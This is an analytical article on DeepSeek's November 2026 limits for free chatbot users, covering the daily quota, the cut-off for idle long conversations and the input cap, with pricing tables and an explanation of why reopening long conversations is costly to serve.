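# DeepSeek's limits on free users, November 2026

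## DeepSeek's free chatbot before November 2026

In mid-November 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began to ration its free chatbot. It set a daily quota, capped single messages at about 40,000 characters, and stopped users from continuing long conversations they had left idle for more than seven days. Users reported the restrictions on Sunday 15 November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). In notices inside the app, DeepSeek blamed a shortage of computing power.

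Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Few people outside the field had heard of it until January 2025, when it released a chatbot app and a model that "stunned Silicon Valley and markets" (The Japan Times, 2025). The app soon displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store (Ning, 2025, *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out*). Since then, DeepSeek has sometimes had trouble finding enough servers.

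### The app, the API and the open weights

The November limits applied to DeepSeek's free tier, its mobile app and website, where anyone with an account can type a question or upload a file without paying. At the app's launch, DeepSeek (2025) promised "100% FREE - No ads, no in-app purchases", partly to protect people from imitators who might try to bill them. That promise still held on 17 November 2026, after the new limits had taken effect, when ifanr's *DeepSeek 不限额的用法，都在这里了* (2026), a guide to ways around them, noted that the app had no membership to buy. The chatbot therefore earned no subscription or advertising revenue, while every reply used server time. Free users who hit the quota also could not pay to continue in the same window.

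DeepSeek does sell access to its API, the interface through which developers' own software calls the models. For example, a company that wants to sort its customers' emails can write a program that sends each email to the API and gets text back. Developers load credit in advance, and DeepSeek deducts a fee for the text that goes in and the text that comes out. In early September 2026, DeepSeek's price list for developers, *Models & Pricing*, listed limits of 2,500 simultaneous requests for the smaller model, V4-Flash, and 500 for the larger V4-Pro. These limits are separate from the ones that chatbot users ran into in November, as 刘 (2026) pointed out in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* for the business news outlet Yicai.

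DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' weights for free. These are the numbers, set during training, that make up each model. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI review*. That is far too many for a home computer, so in practice other companies run the models on their own machines and sell access. SiliconFlow, a Chinese cloud service, offers V4-Flash, and Google Cloud's documentation for customers has a page on an older model, *DeepSeek R1 (0528)*. A person who can no longer get an answer from DeepSeek's app can therefore still use a DeepSeek model elsewhere, though probably for a fee and without their existing conversation.

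### Tokens and context

DeepSeek bills developers by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a short word, part of a longer word, or one or two Chinese characters. *Token 用量计算*, DeepSeek's help page on counting tokens, gives approximate rates of 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character, which vary somewhat between models.

Suppose someone pastes in an English contract of 10,000 characters and asks when it expires. The contract comes to about 3,000 tokens and the question to perhaps 15. The model answers in 100. Then the person asks whether the contract can be renewed, which takes another 10 tokens. To answer that, the model needs more than the 10 new tokens: it needs the contract, the first question and its own first answer as well, about 3,125 tokens in all. This is the context, everything the model must take into account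 for its next reply. It grows with each exchange, even when the new questions are short. (Stored results from earlier replies can spare the model some of the work, if DeepSeek still has them.)

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. On the API, DeepSeek gives its V4 models a window of 1 million tokens, or about 3.3 million English characters or 1.7 million Chinese characters by its own rule of thumb. Few people will ever fill that, but it lets a user continue one conversation for weeks, even one that contains a whole thesis or a long role-playing story, and on the free tier DeepSeek pays for it.

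### February 2025: no new credit for developers

The first rationing to make international news affected paying customers. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported that on Thursday 6 February 2025 DeepSeek stopped developers from adding credit to their API accounts. The top-up button on the website turned grey. "Currently server resources are tight," DeepSeek explained in the notice that Ning quoted. It said that it wanted to avoid disrupting customers' business and that they could still spend their existing credit.

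That credit bought less after 8 February, when an introductory discount on the API ended and the price of output from DeepSeek's main model rose from $0.27 to $1.10 per million tokens, according to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge*. A developer with $10 left could get about 9 million tokens of output, down from 37 million, and could not add more credit.

DeepSeek resumed accepting payments after nearly three weeks. The Japan Times reported that a company representative still warned customers that server capacity would remain short during the daytime, in a WeChat group whose authenticity reporters had checked. DeepSeek later set its prices to account for the daytime shortage.

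DeepSeek put some restrictions on new sign-ups for the app and website, according to Silicon UK, so a newcomer might have to wait. People who already had a free account lost nothing from these restrictions or from the freeze on credit. For those weeks, DeepSeek came closer to protecting free users than paying customers, though a company short of servers might have been expected to put paying customers first.

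### April and May 2026: expert mode

Until 8 April 2026, everybody who opened the chatbot got the same thing. That day, DeepSeek's website began to offer a choice between a "quick mode" for everyday conversation and an "expert mode" for harder problems such as mathematics. From the start, expert mode did not accept files, and its users had to queue at busy hours. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026) interpreted the split as a way to steer traffic and limit quotas while computing power was scarce, and as a possible trial run for a chatbot that would no longer be completely free. The first explanation looks right in hindsight, but the second remains unconfirmed.

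In May, according to the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, DeepSeek announced that it would limit how often free users could repeat a request within a short time, and it stopped them from uploading files in expert mode. The Herald's article, which the finance portal Eastmoney reposted as *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), is the fullest account, but it does not include the number of repeats allowed.

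According to the Herald, DeepSeek chose those two things because it was targeting heavy users who had connected the free website to automated programs on their own computers, getting for free what developers pay for through the API. IntenseRP is one such program. It links SillyTavern, a program popular for role-play with AI characters, to DeepSeek's website by operating the site's buttons. *DeepSeek Behavior*, IntenseRP's manual, describes a function that presses "Regenerate" whenever the same prompt comes in twice, which is the kind of use a cap on repeated requests would catch. It also describes a function that sends a very long prompt as a text file to get past the limit on typed input.

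The same manual supports the Herald's account of file uploads, but the Herald is the only source for the cap on repeated requests. The manual's early June 2026 version includes a warning that file upload no longer works in expert mode because DeepSeek removed it. This is decent evidence, since IntenseRP's developers had a practical reason to notice the change and no reason to exaggerate it. The warning also implies that DeepSeek added uploads to expert mode after the April launch and withdrew them within weeks.

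### August 2026: peak and off-peak prices

DeepSeek next tightened its terms for developers, this time by raising prices. It had cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent at the end of May and called the cut permanent. About six weeks later, it announced a peak-hour surcharge that would roughly double the normal rate for V4-Pro, citing the need for "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service (Forkast, 2026). On 13 August, it published much larger increases. Output from either model would cost more than four times as much as before at peak hours, according to Rai's (2026) Bloomberg report, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. DeepSeek had warned customers the week before that prices would rise, but had not said by how much. It now said its aim was "to allocate resources more reasonably".

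Peak hours took up seven hours of the day in Beijing, three in the morning, starting at 9 a.m., and four in the afternoon, starting at 2 p.m. TechNode gave the starting date as 17 August and Rai gave it as 16 August, possibly because of time zones. By early September, DeepSeek had limited the peak rates to Monday through Friday.

| US dollars per million tokens | V4-Flash, off-peak | V4-Flash, peak | V4-Pro, off-peak | V4-Pro, peak |
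|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Input, cache miss | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Output | 0.66 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| Output before the change | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The new rates in the table come from DeepSeek and the old ones from Rai. A cache hit means DeepSeek still has stored results for a piece of text, and a cache miss means it must compute them again.

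DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day before. It offered off-peak discounts until 5 September 2025, when it ended them and changed its rates, according to a company post cited in Blockchain News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025). The 2026 version was harsher, because even the off-peak price was more than twice the old one. A developer who moved all work to the Chinese night would still pay $0.66 for output that had cost $0.28. SiliconFlow, which sets its own prices for the V4-Flash model it hosts, switched to time-based pricing on 1 September.

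The first question about the 10,000-character contract would cost a developer about $0.0015 on V4-Flash at peak hours. If 500,000 tokens of old conversation came before the question, with no stored results, the input alone would cost 22 cents. Users of the free chatbot paid nothing in either case, before August or after, so they had no financial reason to wait for the evening or keep their conversations short.

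### Were the November limits the first?

21st Century Business Herald acknowledges in an article on Eastmoney that, strictly speaking, DeepSeek had already changed its rules for free users in May. The Herald still used its headline to describe the new limits as the first on free users since DeepSeek's founding. It argues that the May change was different in kind because it was a tentative move against people who used automated programs to exploit free access.

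That defence works for the cap on repeated requests, which someone typing questions by hand might never reach. It works less well for file uploads, which DeepSeek removed for every free user of expert mode, including a student with one PDF and no software beyond a browser.

As early as May 2024, DeepSeek stated on its price page that its V2 model could handle a context of 128,000 tokens but that its API and website allowed only 32,000. By DeepSeek's current rule of thumb, 32,000 tokens is about 53,000 Chinese characters. That was the limit for an entire conversation, and it is not much more than the 40,000 characters that users reported in November 2026 as the limit for a single message. Paying developers had the same 32,000-token limit, so it is a stretch to call it a limit on free users. The restriction on sign-ups in February 2025 did apply specifically to the free chatbot, but it didn't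 limit how much people could use it.

DeepSeek had also capped message length before November 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes the maximum as "reduced" to about 40,000 characters, which implies an earlier, higher cap, and IntenseRP's developers were already working around DeepSeek's input limits in June.

The headline is wrong as it stands, but the evidence supports the narrower claim that November brought the first daily quota. None of the reports on the earlier episodes mentions one, and a TechRadar review from earlier in 2026 still listed the chat app as free and unlimited. Before November, ordinary users might have had to queue or do without a feature, but they could keep asking questions as long as the servers were working.

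## What the new limits are

In November 2026, DeepSeek began turning away free users who had reached a daily limit, even when its servers were up. It did not publish a list of the new rules, so outsiders know about them only from screenshots of in-app notices, users' reports of the limits they reached, and a few journalists who tried the chatbot.

### The daily quota

A user who reached the quota saw the message "因服务器繁忙，使用额度已达上限", or roughly "Because the servers are busy, your usage has reached its limit". Yicai reported on 16 November that some people saw it after less than two hours of continuous use. They could then wait or use another service, and the notice, as the press quoted it, offered no other option.

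Yicai Global published an English version of the notice that includes the word "daily," but the Chinese line has no word for "day." Chinese outlets also call the quota daily in their own descriptions, presumably because users got their access back the next day. Nobody reported what time the quota resets. It could reset at midnight in Beijing, 24 hours after a user's first message, or on some other schedule.

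It is also unclear what DeepSeek counts. 3DNews, a Russian technology site, called it a quota on messages, but it could just as well be a quota on tokens or time. The difference matters a lot to people with long conversations. Suppose two people each send 60 messages in two hours, one in a new conversation and the other in a story that already runs to 200,000 tokens, and each question and answer together add 500 tokens. If DeepSeek counts messages or minutes, both reach the limit at the same time. If it counts the whole context with every message, the first person uses about 0.9 million tokens in all 60 messages, and the second passes that total on the fifth. So "under two hours" is hard to interpret without knowing what the person was doing, which the reports leave out.

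The best evidence on how the quota works was published before anyone reported reaching it. On 14 November, *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026), an article on the technology news site IT之家 (IT Home), described what developers had found in the code of DeepSeek's chat website. While the page is visible, the code fetches the user's quota status for each model from DeepSeek's servers every five minutes, with the text to display. When a quota runs out, a bar appears above the input box. One of the prepared messages is an instruction to try again once the quota recovers.

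That message and the notice users saw in November share the same eight characters, 使用额度已达上限, so they probably belong to the same system. If they do, DeepSeek keeps a separate count for each model, and a user who has reached the limit on one might still be able to use another. That would also mean DeepSeek can reword the notice without an app update, and could probably change the allowance in the same way. This is uncertain because developers linked the code to a rumoured paid plan and DeepSeek had not confirmed what it was for.

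The quota may not be fixed. DeepSeek blamed busy servers, which would fit an allowance that shrinks at peak hours and grows at night. 21st Century Business Herald reported that some foreign chatbots switched in 2026 from a set number of free conversations to restrictions that depend on current load. A user could test this on DeepSeek by doing the same work at 10 a.m. and 3 a.m., but no outlet reported such a test.

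### The inactivity cut-off

For old conversations, DeepSeek gave a slightly different reason, insufficient computing power ("算力不足"). It told users it no longer supported long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days. They could open a new conversation or export their history to another app, according to *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Chaping that largely defended the company.

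DeepSeek did not delete the old conversations. Most affected users could still read them in full but could not send new messages in them, according to users' posts that the news portal Phoenix reviewed for *DeepSeek开始限额了，这里是一份最全“搬家”手册* (2026), a guide to moving conversations elsewhere. One user wanted DeepSeek to summarize an old conversation, to paste into a new one as background, but could not ask because the request would have been a new message. Phoenix advised readers to get their summaries while their conversations still accepted messages.

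Some users found the deadline was 72 hours instead of seven days. Yicai, Phoenix and the technology outlet Zhidx (*DeepSeek长对话受限，网友喊话梁文锋：收点钱吧*, 2026) all reported both figures. The wording may have differed too. Phoenix reported that conversations past 72 hours were "temporarily" unavailable, which sounds milder than "no longer supported".

DeepSeek has not explained the two figures. It may have set a shorter deadline for the longest conversations or the heaviest users, or it may have been testing two versions of the rule. It is less likely to have switched from one figure to the other, since outlets reported both on 16 November and again on the 17th.

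DeepSeek also did not disclose how many tokens or messages make a conversation "long", or whether rereading a conversation counts as activity or only sending a message does. On a literal reading of the notice, one message every six days should keep a conversation going, or one every two days for somebody with the 72-hour deadline. The clock seems to run separately for each conversation, so using DeepSeek every day would not protect a conversation left idle. Zhidx gave the example of people who keep several interactive stories in separate windows. They may chat daily and still leave one story alone for more than a week.

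### The input cap

The third restriction limits how much text a person can send at once. Users reported a limit of about 40,000 characters, but the notice Zhidx quoted contains no number, only a request to shorten the text and try again. Anyone who got the notice could also split the text over several messages. None of the outlets that called this a reduction gave the old limit, so it is unclear how much tighter the new one was.

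TechNode specified Chinese characters. At DeepSeek's rate of 0.6 tokens each, 40,000 of them make about 24,000 tokens. The same number of English characters makes only 12,000 tokens, or perhaps 6,500 words. If DeepSeek counts characters, the cap therefore allows half as many tokens in English. If it counts tokens and users estimated the characters, an English message could have twice as many characters as a Chinese one. The reports came mostly from people writing in Chinese, so they don't show which it counts.

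In one test, uploading a file did not get around the cap. Zhidx uploaded the 430-page prospectus for the stock market listing of Anthropic, an American AI company. DeepSeek replied that, for lack of computing power, it could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens, but it read only ten pages. That makes sense if the token limit took effect first, because 10,000 tokens over ten pages is about 3,300 English characters per page, which is normal for a densely printed legal document.

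The table compares these limits with two figures for a whole context. The conversions use DeepSeek's rule of thumb.

| | Tokens | Chinese characters | English characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typed message, November 2026 | 24,000 (Chinese) or 12,000 (English) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| One uploaded file, in Zhidx's test | 10,000 | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| Whole conversation, May 2024 | 32,000 | 53,000 | 107,000 |
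| API context window, 2026 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 million | 3.3 million |

A user can therefore get more text into the chatbot by pasting it than by attaching it, at least in Chinese. The limits are awkward for people trying to move an old conversation into a new chat. Chaping described authors with 400,000 or 500,000 characters of fiction in a single chat. To move 400,000 characters, an author would have to paste ten messages of the maximum length, about 240,000 tokens in all, which would also use up the daily quota. Moving a summary is more realistic, but DeepSeek won't write one inside the old chat.

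### One message or the whole conversation?

An employee of a Shanghai start-up that builds agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps) gave 21st Century Business Herald a much gloomier interpretation. In the Herald's paraphrase, the employee said DeepSeek had cut the context of a single round of dialogue to about 40,000 characters, which would make it much harder for users to refine a complex task over many exchanges. The employee also said that ordinary office jobs, such as translating or understanding a report, converting a file or checking a complete set of code, would become impossible in the chatbot.

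This seems to confuse a cap on one message with a cap on the whole context, which also includes earlier messages and the model's answers.

If the cap applies to each message, a user can paste a 100,000-character Chinese report in three parts. The parts total about 60,000 tokens, a small fraction of the context window DeepSeek offers on the API, though it has not disclosed whether free users get the same window. Splitting the report is inconvenient, but the user can still have each part translated as it goes in and then ask questions about the whole report. Checking a program with a million characters of code is harder because it would take at least 25 messages, and few people would do that by hand.

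If the cap applies to the whole context, the same report does not fit. The user could still translate it in pieces, but could not have the model check whether the last chapter contradicts the first. An editing session with 1,000 characters per exchange would fill the context after 40 exchanges. A report of 10,000 characters would still fit, with room for its translation. Under either reading of the cap, "impossible" is too strong for most of the office jobs on the list.

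The evidence favours a cap on single messages. Nearly all the outlets describe the limit as applying to a single input, and a request to shorten the text makes more sense for a message someone is about to send than for a conversation that has grown too long. The inactivity cut-off is further evidence. If DeepSeek had cut every context to 40,000 characters, no conversation would take much computing power to resume, and the company would have had little reason to block long ones after a week of inactivity.

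Each conversation also seems to have a separate limit. Zhidx quoted another notice, which told users that they had reached the maximum number of messages and should start a new conversation. DeepSeek did not disclose that number either. Unlike users who exhaust the daily quota, those who reach this limit can continue immediately in a new window. The notice could easily have led people to think that the daily quota also counts messages.

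The start-up employee's worry about reports is also partly justified, though for another reason. If Zhidx's test was typical, someone who uploads a long PDF and asks for a summary gets a summary of only the opening pages. That would trouble an office worker far more than the cap on typed text. But this was only one test, and Zhidx did not establish whether every user had the same file limit.

### When the limits began

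Zhidx supports TechNode's date of Sunday 15 November. It reported on Monday 16 November that word of the restrictions had begun to spread online the day before. Later articles by Phoenix and Chaping also give the 15th. These outlets may all have relied on the same social media posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be, but no other report contradicts them.

Most other outlets date the story to the 16th, when it became national news. "DeepSeek usage quota has reached its limit" trended that day on Weibo, a Chinese social network, according to The Paper's *DeepSeek“限额”？多名网友反馈收到提示：使用额度已达上限* (2026).

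The three limits may not have started together. In its guide of 17 November, Phoenix reported that the blocked conversations came first, on the 15th, and that complaints about the input cap and the quota had multiplied by the 17th. But its technology desk, 凤凰网科技, had already described all three limits in *DeepSeek被曝收紧App及网页端额度* (2026), published at 12:42 p.m. on the 16th. Any gap was therefore short, and it may only reflect how long people took to run into each limit, since an old conversation fails on the first attempt but a quota runs out only after some use.

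DeepSeek could have applied the limits to a few people before the 15th without anyone reporting it. The website code that IT Home described was already in place by the morning of the 14th, which suggests that DeepSeek was preparing the limits, but IT Home did not report any users who had reached them.

### Who the limits covered

The Paper and Chaping confirmed that the limits covered only the app and website, so developers could still send long texts or resume old conversations through the API. The limits also seem to have affected non-Chinese users. Phoenix cited a member of DeepSeek's forum on Reddit, an American site, who could continue only a few of many old chats.

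It is less clear whether the limits applied to every free user. Phoenix reported that the input cap affected "some users", and most other reports are similarly cautious. On 17 November Phoenix tried one of its own conversations from January 2025, and DeepSeek's answer still drew on the earlier exchanges. That might mean that some accounts were unaffected. But Phoenix did not say how long the conversation was or when it was last used, and the limits would not have affected a short or recently active one anyway.

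The two deadlines are better evidence of unequal treatment, since they show that DeepSeek did not give everyone the same notice. DeepSeek could have applied the quota and the input cap to everyone and still heard complaints from only a minority, because, as Chaping pointed out, someone who asks about ten questions a day would hardly notice the restrictions.

### What DeepSeek has announced since

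DeepSeek gave its reason for the limits in pop-ups shown to users. By the evening of 16 November, it had made no separate announcement and offered no timetable for relaxing the limits, according to *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026), a report by the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报). When Phoenix checked DeepSeek's public status page that day, it showed every service running normally. This was accurate in a way, because the chatbot was not broken and DeepSeek was limiting its use on purpose.

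A week later the limits appeared to be unchanged. On 23 November the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished *免费AI的好日子，到头了？* (2026), which still described the quota, the seven-day deadline and the cap of about 40,000 characters. Like the earlier coverage, it relied on users' reports, so it is modest evidence that DeepSeek had not changed the figures.

On 27 November the Chongqing news site CQNews published an item headlined *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？* (2026), or "DeepSeek quietly launches a function for checking charges: is the free lunch ending?" Such a function would not itself change the limits, and it might concern only the API, which DeepSeek already charged for. DeepSeek is not known to have made an official statement about the limits, or to have relaxed them, in the rest of November or the first days of December. It could have adjusted the quota in that time without many people noticing,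 since it never disclosed the quota's size.

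## Why long and idle conversations are expensive to serve

A conversation doesn't use up the servers while it sits idle, as Chaping argued on behalf of people who had sent nothing for seven days and found their old conversations blocked. The expense comes when they return, because DeepSeek may have to process the entire conversation again before the model can answer even a "hello".

### What happens when a user sends a message

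A language model retains nothing between messages, so each time a user presses send, DeepSeek's software assembles the whole context and gives it to the model.

The model starts with prefill, the stage in which it processes the context. It already has all these tokens, so it can work on many of them at once. They pass through a stack of layers, and in most layers the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key is a bit like the label on a folder, and the value is like the folder's contents. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with the keys of earlier tokens and draws mainly on the values of the best matches. For example, when a late clause of a contract mentions "the tenant", the best matches might be in the opening line, which gives the tenant's name.

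After prefill, the model produces its reply one token at a time, a stage called decoding. It can't work on many tokens at once here because each token depends on the one before. Each also needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. If the servers discarded these, a 500-token reply in a 120,000-token conversation would require the model to process the conversation 500 times, or 60 million tokens in all. So the servers keep the keys and values in a store called the KV cache and add to it as the reply grows, which means the model processes the 120,000 tokens only once.

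The cache is also useful for the next message. In the earlier contract example, the follow-up question brought the context to about 3,125 tokens, of which only 10 were new. If DeepSeek still has the results for the other 3,115, the model processes just the 10 new tokens; otherwise it processes all 3,125, which is still quick. The difference is much larger when the context contains a novel or a year of role-play.

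While the model writes, the cache has to be in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that run the model. That memory is fast, expensive and limited, so the larger each user's cache, the fewer users a machine can serve at once.

### How DeepSeek shrank the cache

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how large a cache can get. It has 61 layers. In each one it stores 512 numbers per token, a compressed form from which it can recover the keys and values, and another 64 that carry the token's position. At two bytes per number, that makes:

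61 × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

The cache takes up about 70 kB for each token, which might be three or four letters long. A conversation of 200,000 Chinese characters is about 120,000 tokens by DeepSeek's rule of thumb, so its cache would take 8.4 GB. Ten such conversations would more than fill a GPU with 80 GB of memory, even without the model itself.

DeepSeek's next designs aimed to reduce different parts of the cost. V3.2, from 2025, introduced what DeepSeek calls sparse attention. A small component scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model uses only the best-scoring ones. This saves computation, but DeepSeek still has to store every token's results because any of them might be relevant later.

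V4 reduced the storage as well, mainly by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash needs 7 percent of V3.2's cache and 10 percent of its computation for each new token in a context of one million tokens. The larger V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the cache and 27 percent of the computation.

The most important model for November is V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September 2026. It launched on the website, in the app and on the API at the same time, according to ifanr's *DeepSeek发布新模型，Flash把Pro给干掉了* (2026), so free users got it too. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the part of the model's cache that grows with the conversation takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash.

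Only four of the 40 layers store their own entries for the whole context, and most of the others reuse them. Three of those four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry uses 288 bytes for 512 four-bit values and their scaling factors, and 68 bytes for a short key used in the relevance search. At 356 bytes per entry, the total is 890 bytes per token, so the cache for the 200,000-character conversation is about 107 MB, compared with 8.4 GB on V3.

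DeepSeek also made prefill cheaper, though by much less. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses only 8 billion of them per token in prefill, because most of the context passes through only the lower half of the layers. It uses 16 billion for each token it writes. V3 used 37 billion in both stages. From V3 to V4.1 Flash, the cache per token shrank by a factor of 79, but the number of weights used per token in prefill shrank by a factor of less than five. Keeping a conversation's results is therefore very cheap for DeepSeek now, but computing them again is still fairly expensive.

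### What DeepSeek keeps on disk, and for how long

GPU memory is too expensive to hold the caches of idle users. In August 2024, DeepSeek began saving caches from its API on disks, which are slower but much cheaper. DeepSeek (2024) credited the compact cache format of its V2 model for making this practical, and believed it was the first large provider to do it on this scale.

DeepSeek's API help page, *Context Caching*, describes how this worked in mid-2026. For each request, the system saved one point at the end of the user's message and another at the end of the reply. For long texts, it also saved points at fixed intervals. If the next request began with exactly the same text up to a saved point, that part counted as a cache hit and the rest as a miss.

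A cache match has to start from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Continuing a conversation normally gets a hit on all the earlier text, but editing the first message forces the model to recompute everything from the edit onward. Regenerating the last answer should still get a hit, since the saved point at the end of the question hasn't changed.

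DeepSeek does not guarantee cache hits. It deletes a saved cache that is no longer in use, "usually within a few hours to a few days", according to the help page. According to the engineers' report on V4.1 Flash, the main part of the cache stays on disk for at least 72 hours.

The model also uses some detailed results for the latest 128 tokens. DeepSeek keeps these in the servers' ordinary memory for only a few minutes, but recomputing them takes little compute. If a user returns to the 120,000-token conversation after two days, DeepSeek loads about 107 MB from disk and the model reprocesses 128 old tokens. If the user returns after DeepSeek has deleted the saved cache, the model has to reprocess all 120,000.

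Both sources describe DeepSeek's models and API in general, and neither gives separate rules for the free chatbot. DeepSeek probably doesn't run a second, less efficient system for free users, but it has not confirmed that retention times are the same for the chatbot as for the API.

Developers see the difference between a hit and a miss on their bills. DeepSeek lowered its prices when it launched V4.1 Flash, and Franzen (2026), who covered the launch for the technology site VentureBeat, gave the new rates in dollars:

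| US dollars per million tokens, V4.1 Flash | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Input, cache miss | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Output | 0.60 | 1.20 |

A cache miss costs 50 times as much as a hit. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026), published by Yicai, lists prices in yuan with the same proportions: 0.02 for a hit, 1 for a miss and 4 for output. Under the August prices for V4-Flash, a miss cost about 31 times as much as a hit. The gap widened because DeepSeek cut the price of hits the most, which is consistent with the much smaller cache.

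### Reopening a 200,000-character conversation

Chaping estimated that reopening a 200,000-character conversation after a week, even just to say "你好" ("hello"), puts as much load on DeepSeek's servers as 15 to more than 40 ordinary turns in the same conversation. This estimate can be checked against the API prices.

Let L be the number of tokens already in the conversation, n the number in the new message and r the number in the reply. With the price per token for each category, the two costs are:

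Ordinary turn = L × hit + n × miss + r × output

Reopened turn = (L + n) × miss + r × output

The only difference is that the old conversation is priced as a cache miss instead of a cache hit. For 200,000 Chinese characters, L is about 120,000 tokens, which at off-peak rates cost 0.036 cents as a hit and 1.8 cents as a miss.

An ordinary turn might have a 50-token message and a 500-token reply. It costs about 0.067 cents. Slightly more than half of that is for the old conversation, and nearly all the rest is for the reply. The reopened turn, with a one-token greeting and a 50-token reply, costs 1.8 cents, about 27 times as much. Both costs double at peak hours.

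The ratio depends heavily on the length of the ordinary replies. If they average 100 tokens, as they might in casual chat, reopening costs as much as 42 ordinary turns. If they average 1,500, it costs as much as 14. Chaping's range holds for replies of about 100 to 1,400 tokens, which covers most conversations. It does not hold if the user has the model reason at length before each answer, because that reasoning counts as output. With 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer in every ordinary turn, reopening costs as much as about seven turns. The ratio cannot exceed 50, the ratio between the two input prices, so "more than 40" is close to the maximum.

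Conversation length matters even more. The next table uses the same 50-token message and 500-token reply for the ordinary turn, and the same greeting for the reopened one.

| Length of old conversation | Ordinary turn, cents | Reopened turn, cents | Reopened turn equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Chinese characters (3,000 tokens) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.5 turns |
| 50,000 characters (30,000 tokens) | 0.04 | 0.45 | 11 turns |
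| 200,000 characters (120,000 tokens) | 0.07 | 1.8 | 27 turns |
| 1.7 million characters (1 million tokens) | 0.33 | 15 | 45 turns |

This is a good reason to block only long conversations. Reopening a short one costs DeepSeek hardly more than an ordinary turn, so blocking it would annoy people and save almost nothing.

API prices are only an indirect measure of computing, because DeepSeek sets them and charges double at peak hours for the same work. They may also include a profit, or a discount to attract developers. A cruder measure is the number of weights the model uses, which is 8 billion for each token it processes in prefill and 16 billion for each token it writes. By that count, reopening the 200,000-character conversation equals roughly 100 ordinary turns with 500-token replies. This probably overstates the burden, because GPUs work much more efficiently when they process many tokens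 at once than when they produce them one by one. The count also leaves out the work of storing and loading the cache. Still, it suggests that Chaping's estimate isn't inflated.

DeepSeek pays this cost only on a returning user's first message. Processing that message caches the old conversation again, so the second message is an ordinary turn. A returning user who stays for a hundred messages is therefore not much more expensive than anyone else with a long conversation. Serving someone who returns once a week for one or two messages is wasteful, because DeepSeek has to reprocess the old conversation each time for so few messages.

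### Does the cut-off save memory or recomputation?

Yicai explained the restrictions by pointing out that each reply takes more computing and cache as a conversation grows. This is equally true of long conversations that people use every day, which DeepSeek did not block, so it does not explain the rule about inactivity. The Chinese press offered two explanations for that rule.

According to an unnamed analysis cited by Southern Metropolis Daily, idle conversations keep occupying scarce GPU memory, and DeepSeek wanted to free that memory for people who were actively chatting. Chaping instead said that DeepSeek had already deleted the caches of idle conversations and wanted to avoid recomputing them.

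DeepSeek's documentation clearly supports Chaping's account. DeepSeek stores the caches it keeps for later use on disk, and the only part held in faster memory expires within minutes. A conversation that has been idle for a week should therefore occupy no GPU memory. Even if it did, DeepSeek could delete the cache without blocking the conversation, and the user would notice nothing except perhaps a slower first reply. The text itself takes up well under a megabyte, and DeepSeek kept it anyway, since most affected users could still read their old messages.

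The memory explanation would make more sense for a company that kept its caches on GPUs and ran a model like V3, which needed 8.4 GB for one long conversation. A weaker version could be true of DeepSeek, since disks fill up too and there is no reason to store the cache of a conversation that the user can no longer resume. But DeepSeek's V4 system was already set up to discard the least recently used caches when it needed space, so freeing disk space did not require a new rule for users.

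Chaping's explanation also accounts for what DeepSeek refused and what it allowed. The model does no work when a user rereads an old conversation, but it must run a complete prefill to summarize one, as one user wanted, however short the request.

Some users reported a cut-off of 72 hours. Two months earlier, DeepSeek's engineers had given the same figure as the minimum life of a saved cache. If DeepSeek blocks conversations once it stops guaranteeing their caches, it never has to recompute a long one. The matching figures are the best available evidence that the rule is about deleted caches, but they are not proof, because two teams could independently choose a round number like three days.

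The seven-day deadline is harder to explain. Between the third day and the seventh, DeepSeek might have deleted the cache but would still have to let the user continue. It may keep caches for longer than it guarantees. DeepSeek (2026) advertised at launch that V4.1 Flash needs only an eighth of the disk space that V4-Flash needed. With the same disks and traffic, caches that used to last three days could last more than three weeks. Traffic grew a great deal that autumn, so the real figure could well be around a week, but DeepSeek has not published one.

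If caches do disappear after three days, the seven-day rule can raise DeepSeek's costs. A user who sends "hello" every six days to keep a long story open triggers a full recomputation each time, at 1.8 cents for 200,000 characters. Without the rule, the same user might have left the story alone for months. Under a 72-hour rule, a user who sent a greeting every two days would do so while the cache was still in place, and the old text would cost about 0.04 cents each time. The shorter deadline, which users liked less, would therefore make more sense for DeepSeek.

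### What the input cap and the daily quota save

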